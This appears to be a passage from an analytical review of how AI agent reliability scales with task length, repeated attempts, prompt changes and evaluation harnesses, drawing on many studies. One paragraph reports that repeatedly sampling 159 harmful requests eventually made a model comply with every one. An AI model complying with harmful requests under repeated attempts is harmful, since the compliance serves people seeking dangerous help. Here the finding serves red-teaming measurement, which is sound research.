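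The result for human-timed tasks is a serious weakness. When Zhao used only the tasks with estimated times, none of the newer intervals was entirely below one there either. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved closer to one. In the newer release, the median 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for the human-timed ones and 0.98 for the estimated ones, though the last figure covers fewer models. Some of the apparent rise in hazard may therefore come from combining two kinds of task.

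The analysis also depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify:

- Runs from different batches are independent once the task is fixed.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and the choice of which tasks to repeat doesn't distort it.
- The average success curve is log-logistic.
- A task that takes a person t minutes carries the same risks as the first t minutes of a longer task.

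Without the last assumption, k above 1 may mean only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. METR's data can't distinguish this from a hazard that rises during a task, because no task appears in them at two lengths.

Zhao's single-author preprint doesn't correct for the many intervals it reports. AI assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude, did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. One line of algebra is enough to verify the formula for the shift, but the conclusions about METR's models need independent replication.

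### Many attempts at one problem

Differences among problems also change how the overall failure rate falls with repeated attempts, when one success is enough. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1-p)^n, or about e^(-np) for small p. Each problem's failure rate therefore falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

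The average failure rate falls much more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every problem were equally hard. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts per problem would solve about 86% of them. Gemma-2B actually solved 7.1%.

Brown and colleagues found that -ln(coverage) often follows a power law in n. When coverage is close to 1, -ln(coverage) is nearly equal to the average failure rate, so the failure rate follows the same law. The fit was good for most models and tasks but poor for some, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematical proofs.

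Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential laws for individual problems can produce a power law on average. Suppose p varies among problems according to a Beta(a,b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a-1)(1-p)^(b-1). To average the failure rate, one multiplies this density by (1-p)^n and integrates from 0 to 1. The integral has the same form as the one that normalises the density, with b+n in place of b. The average failure rate is therefore

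[Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b+n)/Γ(a+b+n)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't integers. For large n, the second ratio approaches n^(-a), so the average failure rate falls as n^(-a).

The hardest problems determine the exponent. After n attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a success rate below roughly 1/n. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, the share of problems below that level is proportional to n^(-a) when n is large. The parameter b mainly describes the easier problems, so it affects the constant factor but not the exponent.

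For Beta(1,1), every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally common, and the average failure rate after n attempts is exactly 1/(n+1), or 1% after 99 attempts. If every problem instead had a success rate of 50%, the average of this distribution, the failure rate after 99 attempts would be about 10^(-30).

Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distribution doesn't have to be Beta. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a appears for large n only if the density near p = 0 behaves like p^(a-1). They checked the explanation on Pythia, a family of small language models, using 128 mathematics problems, and on larger models using 159 harmful requests, where an attempt succeeded if the model complied. Failure rates fell exponentially on the individual problems and requests, while the averages usually followed power laws.

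Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, since its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every harmful request worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no large group of requests that were nearly impossible for it. The same explanation therefore accounts for both the power laws and this exception.

The theorem applies only when n is large enough for failures to be rare. For the smallest Pythia model, the fitted power law gives a coverage of only about 26% after 10,000 attempts, so its fitted exponent may not hold at larger n. The power law must also end on any finite benchmark, because once n is far above 1/p for the hardest solvable problem, failures on the solvable problems fall exponentially, leaving only failures on the impossible ones.

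The same mixture can explain why curves from different models look alike. Brown and colleagues found that coverage curves within a model family nearly matched after they shifted each one along the logarithmic axis for n. The curves would match exactly if a larger model multiplied every small success rate p by the same factor, because coverage depends on p through the product np. The near match is limited evidence for this, because each model gets its own shift. Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted exponents also rise from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest, whereas shifting a power law leaves its exponent unchanged.

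All this assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that retries in the same conversation can still see its failed attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites work by Yang in which such retries had a higher error rate than fresh ones. Clearing the conversation would remove the failed attempt, but also any diagnosis of what went wrong.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Scoring each step shows directly whether accuracy falls during a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Every turn required nearly the same work, so differences among tasks had little effect on accuracy. The researchers checked each addition against the model's own previous total, so one mistake didn't automatically make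 every later turn wrong.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance would have been 86%.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With error-free histories, models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect, but smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text mattered. When the histories contained more errors, accuracy fell for the large models too. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

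Sinha and colleagues chose and inserted the errors themselves, so difficult runs can't explain their result. This makes it much stronger evidence than watching ordinary runs. In Wang and colleagues' summary of earlier results, for example, GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or the edit may have been difficult from the start.

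Self-conditioning also depends on how the model works. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing history also helped models that didn't reason first. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully prevent self-conditioning.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, among many agents and relies on a stable error rate. In tests on random steps, with the correct starting position supplied, the error rate per step hardly changed as the number of disks grew. A nearly constant hazard is therefore possible when earlier mistakes aren't in the model's input. The tests don't show whether the hazard would stay constant for an agent that had to continue from its own mistakes.

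Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary task is much simpler than real agent work, where an agent can choose among many actions and may undo its mistakes, but they also report self-conditioning in more realistic benchmarks. Their results apply to models from 2025, and they note that further training could change these results.

### One task at several lengths

An evaluator can also run the same task at several lengths. Suppose an agent completes the first hour of a task 80% of the time. Its success rate over the first four hours should be 60% if the hazard falls (k = 0.6), 41% if it is constant (k = 1), and 3% if it rises (k = 2). These predictions are much further apart than those for two runs, and a few dozen runs could distinguish the constant hazard from the rising one.

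*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task at up to five lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of error per step fitted the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden threshold did. But in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A straight line implies that the chance of error rises during a run, but only in one fixed pattern. The comparison included no flexible curve, such as a Weibull, so the constant-error formula could fit best without describing the runs correctly.

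Mittal's projections also show the effect of averaging. The mean reliability per step was 0.61, which would give a success rate of 2% after eight steps and almost zero after 100, but Mittal projects 42% and 24%. The projections probably average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, in which case the most reliable ones account for nearly all the success at 100 steps.

In one of the four tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. With 16 links, a constant hazard would predict 76%, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 67% to 27%, below the predicted 45%. These results suggest a rising hazard, although one smaller model did better with 16 links than with four, so the measurements may be noisy.

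Mittal also found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that removing history helped. The results may differ because Mittal's shortened histories could omit reasoning that the agent still needed, while the dictionary task required little more than the current total. Restarting an agent with a clean history can therefore help only if the new history keeps what the agent needs to finish the task.

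Zhao proposes combining these methods by running nested parts of the same task several times and inserting errors into some of the runs. If the inserted errors make later steps fail more often, earlier mistakes are part of the cause. If later steps also fail more often than earlier ones in runs with a verified correct history, then either the later work is harder or the longer history itself makes failure more likely.

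## Do changes in prompts, tools and test set-up act through one parameter?

Testing an agent at every task length under every change of prompt wording, tools and harness would produce the kind of huge table that a common curve is supposed to replace. If each change only shortened the agent's time horizon, one extra number per change would be enough.

### A shorter horizon or a different curve

On METR's logistic curve, the logit of success is b(ln h - ln t) for task length t, horizon h and slope b. If a disturbance lowers the logit by the same amount d at every length, the new logit is

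b(ln h - ln t) - d = b(ln(h·exp(-d/b)) - ln t).

This is the same curve with the horizon multiplied by exp(-d/b). With d = 1 and b = 0.8, the horizon falls to 29% of its old value, so a ten-hour horizon becomes about 2 hours 50 minutes. An evaluator could measure d on tasks of one length and use it to predict the results at every other length.

Many disturbances would change the shape of the curve instead. For example, an agent with a ten-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 succeeds on 86% of one-hour tasks, and three different disturbances could each cut that to 70%. The first lowers the logit of success by 1 at every task length. The second is a tool fault that ends about 19% of the remaining runs in each hour of task length. The third is a faulty grader that rejects 19% of correct work.

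| Task length | Undisturbed | Logit lowered by 1 | Tool fault | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 27% | 6% | 40% |

An evaluator who tested only one-hour tasks could not tell these disturbances apart, but on ten-hour tasks the success rates range from 6% to 40%. Only the constant change in logit is equivalent to a shorter horizon. Although it is constant in logit, this change lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points on six-minute tasks and by 23 points on ten-hour tasks.

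### Lines of equal success

Varying task length and disturbance strength together shows the difference. On a plot with task length on a logarithmic horizontal axis and disturbance strength on the vertical axis, one line connects the settings with 50% success and another connects those with 80%. If the disturbance only shortens the horizon, the horizontal distance between the lines stays the same as the disturbance gets stronger. In the example, lowering the logit by 1 cuts both the 50% length and the 80% length to 29% of their old values. The tool fault cuts the 50% length to 21% but the 80% length to 33%, so the lines move closer together.

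Lines of equal success support a reduction to one parameter only if an evaluator can predict where they run from a few measurements, such as those along two edges of the grid. Any smooth set of results has such lines, so drawing them is not evidence by itself.

The same idea works for two disturbances. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time normally, 80% with reworded prompts and 75% with tool faults. The odds of success are then 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. If each disturbance lowers the logit by a fixed amount, the odds with both are 9 × (4/9) × (3/9) = 1.33, a success rate of 57%. A measured rate of 40% would mean that rewording does more harm when tools are failing, and the evaluator would have to test the combinations. Subtracting the two drops in percentage points would instead predict 65%, so the evaluator needs to choose the scale before looking at the result.

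If setting A beats setting B in one harness and B beats A in another, and both differences are larger than chance would explain, then no rescaling of the success rate can make the effects of settings and harnesses additive.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The best evidence that a change of conditions can have a simple effect comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one collection of images, then tested them on held-out images from that collection and on images from a different source. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks.

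They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the new data on the vertical axis. They converted both accuracies with the probit transformation, the function z(p) used to calculate the sensitivity d'. Like the logit, the probit stretches the range near 100%, where the relationship between raw accuracies could not stay linear.

After this transformation, the points often lay very close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a later attempt to recreate the test set. For satellite photographs from later years, a line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on the worst-performing region. Changing a model's settings, the length of its training or the number of training images moved the model along the same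 line.

Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a governing parameter for accuracy on the new data in these cases. A line with a slope of 1 would mean that every model's accuracy drops by the same amount on the probit scale when it moves to the new data. With any other slope, the drop differs between strong and weak models, but the prediction still requires only one number per model. The line has to be measured for each new source of data.

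Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of the slope. In it, the inputs in two classes form two bell-shaped clouds, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The probit of its accuracy is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If the new data multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, it multiplies every classifier's probit by α/γ. The clouds may also move in a random direction, but with thousands of input dimensions that direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary, so the move hardly affects accuracy. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 84% falls to 76%, and 97.7% falls to 92%.

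The theory also predicts some of the exceptions. It requires the spread to change by the same factor in every direction, which ordinary random noise doesn't do to photographs. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, the line accounted for 93%. This supports the proposed mechanism much more strongly than another good fit would have.

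The theory also requires the models to have no prior information about the new data. Models first trained on a larger image collection followed a different line on photographs of wildlife from unfamiliar cameras, though not on the satellite photographs. On slides of breast tissue from a new hospital, there was no line. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes noisy data as another problem for this kind of generalisation.

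Even changes that share a label can have very different effects on language models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports accuracy before and after prompt changes on five tasks.

| Change | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased template | IOI | 98% | 71% | 3.0 |
| Rephrased template | UnlearnHP | 97% | 92% | 1.0 |
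| Different language | IOI | 98% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Different language | RAVEL | 90% | 86% | 0.4 |

If rephrasing carried a fixed penalty d, the first two rows should show about the same fall. The rephrasings differed between tasks, so some may have been more disruptive than others. But an evaluator using a single number for "rephrasing" would face the same problem.

### Agent reliability beyond average accuracy

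Agents offer more ways for a disturbance to act, because they take many steps and use tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

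- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the prompt is reworded, tools fail or data formats change.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success and separates successes from failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

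The Princeton team found that average accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run. Recent models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. They also broke fewer safety rules, and their most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

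For each task, outcome consistency is (2p-1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of completing every task has the same accuracy, but its true score is 0.04. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes.

However, the measure still depends on accuracy. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would score 0.81, while one that failed every task would score 1. This makes it harder to interpret the finding that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, since repeated failure counts as consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also estimated p from only five runs, so an agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of its true value of 0.

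Their robustness measure has a similar problem. It divides accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy and caps the ratio at 1. Suppose a disturbance lowers every agent's logit by 1. An agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time would have a robustness of 0.92, while one that succeeds 50% of the time would have 0.54. A new model could therefore appear more robust only because it is more accurate. Subtracting logits instead would separate robustness from accuracy if the disturbance shifts every agent's logit by the same amount.

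The models differed most in how they handled reworded prompts. On τ-bench, most recent models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. The researchers suggest that a customer-service request leaves only a few sensible sequences of actions, however the customer words it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps compound the misunderstanding. If they are right, the accuracy lost to rewording depends on how tightly the task constrains the agent, and no single d applies to both benchmarks.

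Most models coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but the faults may have been too mild to reveal much. The experiment started a fault in 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, however, the test software then retries up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. Robustness to faults and formats also showed no clear relation to task difficulty on GAIA. This is at most weak evidence for a simple law, because almost every ratio is close to 1, which leaves little effect whose shape could be measured.

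### Varying repetition, wording and faults together

Testing disturbances one at a time can't show whether they interact. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) proposes measuring a surface, R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of runs that must all succeed, ε is the strength of the changes to the prompt and λ is the intensity of tool faults. The tasks involve scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and software checks the final state of each simulated system.

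Gupta measured only a small part of the surface. The tests covered two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with two agent designs on 20 tasks, using three values of ε, two of λ and two runs per setting. Gupta used another 320 runs to compare types of fault, for a total of 1,280. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% with the original prompts to 88.12% with the strongest prompt changes, and to 84.0% when tool faults were added.

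We can't tell from these figures whether the two disturbances add up on any scale, because that requires the result for each one alone. Gupta labels 96.88% as the result without any disturbance, but each combination of prompt changes and faults has only 80 runs per model, and no whole number of successes in 80 gives 96.88%. It matches 155 successes in 160, so it probably pools the runs with and without tool faults. The effect of faults is also unclear. In the main results, it is 7.5 points for one agent design and 10 for the other, but the comparison of fault types reports 96.25% success with mixed faults, which leaves little room for a loss that large.

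The comparison of fault types is too small to rank them reliably. Gupta concludes that rate limits, which temporarily block an agent for making too many requests, are the most damaging. But with 80 runs per condition, agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 96.25% with mixed faults, a difference of two runs.

The scale for ε is another obstacle, because doubling ε adds new kinds of change instead of doubling the amount of one kind. At 0.1 the changes include synonyms and reordered instructions, and 0.2 adds irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. A curve in ε might fit the three tested levels but would have no clear meaning between them. The results give a few points on a surface and don't support reducing it to one parameter.

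### The harness is part of what is tested

On the same day in September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model scores higher if it solves games in fewer actions relative to human players, so the scores aren't simple success rates.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from its Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, "max" with the Standard harness and "high" with the Provider Adapter. The full results separate the two conditions.

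| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same effort, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points. Effort has a large effect in the Standard harness but very little in the other, where Astra has almost no room to improve. On a logit scale, the gain from changing harness ranges from 3.7 to 6.7. This range does not necessarily rule out a constant shift, because near 100% a tiny difference in score is a large difference in logit. Going from 98.4% to 99.9%, for example, adds 2.8 logits.

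Going from no reasoning to low effort halves the score in the Standard harness but raises it by 1.3 points in the other. If repeated runs confirmed both changes, effort and harness could not act as two separate contributions to one parameter, whatever the scale. The rise is small, though, so it may be noise.

An earlier experiment suggests why the harness matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long conversations raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and doesn't report the effect of each setting separately, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are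 consistent with its result.

This mechanism is unlikely to lower the logit equally at every length. Deleting old messages can't affect a game that ends before the limit, but in a long game it may remove the most useful early observations. An evaluator would have to compare two harnesses on both short and long tasks before converting an agent's horizon from one to the other.

Comparisons between models go wrong when the harness changes too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored at most 62.7%. Astra is still far ahead, but a large part of the apparent gap came from the harness. The Princeton results may have the same problem, since Rabanser and colleagues ran OpenAI's models through an older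 interface that OpenAI advises developers not to use. They acknowledge that other agent software could produce quite different reliability profiles.

The harness can also change the score without changing the agent's behavior. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an example while auditing τ-bench. To decide whether an agent has succeeded, the benchmark carries out the correct solution in the agent's database and doesn't undo it. The benchmark's own software reads the agent's result before the correct solution can affect it, but Chen's harness scored the database later, so it often graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work.

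When Chen replayed the agents' actions in 4,320 runs on a clean database, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent came first. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not have fixed the ranking. A grader that passes almost every run hides more failures for a weak agent than for a strong one, so the faulty scores had lost much of the information needed to tell the agents apart.

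With the scoring corrected, Chen switched the simulated customer's language to Chinese. This made no clear difference to overall success, but one agent's rate of degenerate runs changed by a factor of two to ten. A single parameter could still explain both results if degenerate runs are rare, because even a large relative change in their rate would then barely affect overall success.

Chen next translated the agent's policy, tool descriptions and error messages, separately and together, in 3,240 runs. Each translation alone was associated with fewer degenerate runs, but the combined effect was not the sum of the separate effects. This is weak evidence of an interaction because the runs came from different periods and the key difference was only 1.11 percentage points. The experiment had a 17% chance of detecting a difference of that size. In a second kind of task, the effect of language had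 the opposite sign, so a correction for language measured on the first kind would have made predictions for the second worse.

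## Where do systems fail under different laws in different ranges?

An AI agent may succeed almost every time up to a certain task size and almost never beyond it, even when a single law governs its success rate at all sizes. Such a sudden drop therefore doesn't establish a change of law like the one between laminar and turbulent flow. The law can also change without a sudden drop.

### What can cause a sudden drop?

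A single smooth curve can be very steep. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 10, success falls from 97% to 3% as task size grows from 0.7 to 1.4 times the curve's midpoint. The same formula holds throughout, and testing more closely spaced sizes makes the drop from one size to the next smaller.

In other systems, such as random 3-SAT, a threshold becomes sharper as the system grows. Observing this requires two separate quantities, one that crosses the threshold (clauses per variable) and one that measures size (the number of variables).

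The cause of failure can also change as tasks get longer. Suppose random slips give an agent a hazard of 0.02 per hour, but after ten hours its harness starts deleting early notes and the hazard rises to 0.05. The agent succeeds at 82% of ten-hour tasks and 64% of fifteen-hour tasks. If its notes had survived, it would have succeeded at 74% of the fifteen-hour tasks. These results show no sudden drop, but ten hours is still a real boundary between regimes, because a larger memory would help only with tasks longer than that.

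### Agents that lose track of their surroundings

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, compare agents to water that looks the same as it warms and then suddenly boils. They built three simulated environments in which the true state is known after every step:

- In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots to meet a series of subgoals.
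- In GraphNav, it has to reach a target room while keeping track of keys, switches and doors.
- In ToolDAG, it calls a series of tools, some of which need the results of earlier calls.

State size is how much the agent must track, and state dependency is how many conditions an action depends on. The main grid combined sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of up to 40 steps. At every step, the agent chose an action, updated a written record of the world, and separately checked whether the action was valid, but this check couldn't change the action.

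In StatefulPuzzle, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at state size 5 and in none at size 20 or above. At size 10, its success varied with dependency. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept succeeding at larger sizes, and its success rate fell most near size 20. In GraphNav, size and dependency both lowered success, so the boundary between success and failure ran diagonally across the grid. In ToolDAG, dependency caused failures even at size 5. State size alone therefore roughly locates the boundary in StatefulPuzzle, but not in GraphNav or ToolDAG.

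Song and Cai count a drop in success between neighbouring settings as a cliff if it exceeds 30 percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level. But the sizes on their grid double at each step, and a smooth curve can also fall by more than 30 points over one doubling. On a log-logistic curve with slope b, the largest drop over a doubling is tanh(b·ln(2)/4), which exceeds 30 points once b is above about 1.8. With a slope of 2, success falls from 80% at half the midpoint to 50% at the midpoint and 20% at twice the midpoint.

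The significance test makes the criterion somewhat stricter. With 100 runs per setting, an observed drop centred on 50% has to be about 46 points to pass, which corresponds to a slope of about 2.9. Passing is evidence that the curve is steep, but the curve could still be smooth.

A finer scan with the dependency fixed at 1, apparently in StatefulPuzzle, found the boundary at a state size of 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. Haiku failed all 100 runs at size 20. If it succeeds half the time at size 14, those failures imply a slope of at least about 10, far steeper than METR's shared slope of about 0.84.

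A smooth curve with a slope of 10 loses only about 18 points when the size increases by one near the midpoint. It would easily pass the 30-point criterion on the doubling grid but fail it on a grid with steps of one, where passing would take a slope of about 17. The four boundary estimates give the position of each model's drop but not its width, so they can't show whether success drops abruptly or falls steeply but smoothly.

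Song and Cai say they use "phase transition" only to describe results on a finite grid. They don't claim a phase transition in the strict physical sense, which involves the limit of very large systems. Their experiment couldn't show a threshold sharpening with system size, because state size is itself the quantity that crosses the threshold.

The choice of environment also favoured a steep result. Song and Cai used StatefulPuzzle for their confirmatory tests because it was the only candidate that passed a pilot with ten runs per setting. To pass, both models' scores had to decline steadily as dependency rose and fall by at least 20 points in one step. The sharp drops in the other two environments make it less likely that this selection fully explains the result. The 40-step limit is also a concern because an agent could not finish a task that needs more steps, however well it kept track of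 its surroundings.

Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later. Their estimates don't support this well, because GPT-4o mini reaches it at a larger size than GPT-4o, the bigger model. The boundary's position may depend more on how a model works with this agent design than on its general ability.

To find out what fails first, they compared the agent's written record with the true state. They counted the record as failed once its agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window of steps, fell below half. They then looked at 61 to 88 failed runs near the boundary for each combination of model and environment.

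| What failed first | Share of analysed runs |
|---|---|
| The record of the world | 71–78% |
| Both at the same step | 22–26% |
| The action | 0–3% |

The record typically failed two steps before the first invalid action. Its average agreement with the true state fell from between 79% and 88% three steps before that action to between 37% and 46% at the time of the action.

This order fits the explanation that agents choose bad actions because they have a false picture of the world. However, the order depends partly on the cutoff. If a record counted as failed once its agreement fell below 90%, it would fail earlier and so come first more often. A direct test would be to replace the agent's record with the true state during a run and check whether the agent then succeeds, much as Sinha and colleagues inserted errors to test their effect. Showing that the cause changes at the boundary would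 also require analyzing the rare failures on the easy side.

### Repeating one operation many times

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used tasks that required little planning and varied only their length. Each task repeats one operation N times: replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of a small alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, or multiplying two strings of N symbols from quantum mechanics. Five models did these tasks without tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

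If each position fails independently at a constant rate β, accuracy on a string of length N should be e^(-βN). In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than an exponential. The length at which accuracy fell to 50%, called N*, ranged from 7 to 344. A statistical comparison rejected the exponential model for every curve.

If the mix of task difficulties is the same at every length, variation in difficulty can't explain this result, because it flattens average curves and these curves steepened. The error rate must therefore have increased with length. The results don't show whether errors became more common towards the end of an answer or whether a long string made them more common from the start.

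Hou and colleagues describe the curves with exp(-β·N·α^(N-1)), where β is now the error rate for a single operation and each extra position multiplies the error rate by α. The fitted values of α range from 1.003 to 1.10. Other two-parameter formulas fit about as well. A Weibull function with a rising hazard fit best for 14 of the 19 curves, and Hou and colleagues' formula fit best for three. Estimates of the characteristic length N* from four such formulas differed by at most 15%, so the data determine N* much better than they determine the law.

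| Model | N* for letter replacement (13-letter alphabet) | N* for addition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested |

Grok 4's characteristic length is more than three times Claude's on letters, but Claude's is more than three times Grok's on addition. A model therefore needs a separate N* for each task. The values may also depend on the prompt format, because each prompt contained ten problems that the model answered in one reply.

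The 19 curves have different shapes, although they seem to fall on one common curve when length is divided by N*, the length at which accuracy is 50%. The points scatter around the common curve by about 0.07 in accuracy, no more than their statistical error. But every curve passes through 50% at N/N* = 1 by construction, so Hou and colleagues also compared the curves' widths, measured between 80% and 20% accuracy as a multiple of N*. Independent errors would give a width of 2. The observed widths ranged from 0.61 to 1.55, with standard errors of about 0.04.

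These differences matter to anyone who uses N* to plan work. According to the fitted formula, a model with the widest curve is 80% accurate at 0.37 times N*, and one with the narrowest curve is 80% accurate at 0.66 times N*. At twice N*, the first still gets 18% of answers right, while the second gets almost none. As with METR's horizons, the ratio predicts results much better near the midpoint than far from it.

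To explain the drop, Hou and colleagues borrow a model from the physics of magnets. Each position is either right or wrong, the prompt pushes every position towards being right, and each pair of positions also interferes at random. The push grows in proportion to N, but the interference grows as N², so it eventually exceeds the push. The N² growth assumes that the interference between two positions doesn't weaken as the string gets longer. With the scaling that physicists normally use, the model produces no sudden drop.

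The magnet model also gives widths of only 0.55 to 0.66, narrower than most of the observed curves. Hou and colleagues present it as an effective description and say the mechanism remains open. *A model of errors in transformers* proposes instead that small errors in attention (the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens) accumulate until they cross a threshold. It also derives a two-parameter law, so a good fit to accuracy alone would not be enough to choose between the explanations.

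Splitting the task gives better evidence that length itself causes errors. If errors were independent, multiplying two long strings in halves would be as likely to fail as multiplying them all at once. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in halves, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136, and working in thirds raised it to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of this benefit because it often made mistakes when joining the parts.

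The characteristic length is a useful scale, but it isn't a boundary between regimes, because one smooth law with a rising error rate describes the results on both sides of it.

### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported a drop of this kind in puzzles. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The four puzzles were Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping (swapping two groups of checkers), River Crossing and Blocks World (restacking blocks). Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

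In tests on puzzles, the results fell into three ranges of puzzle size. On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, all the models failed.

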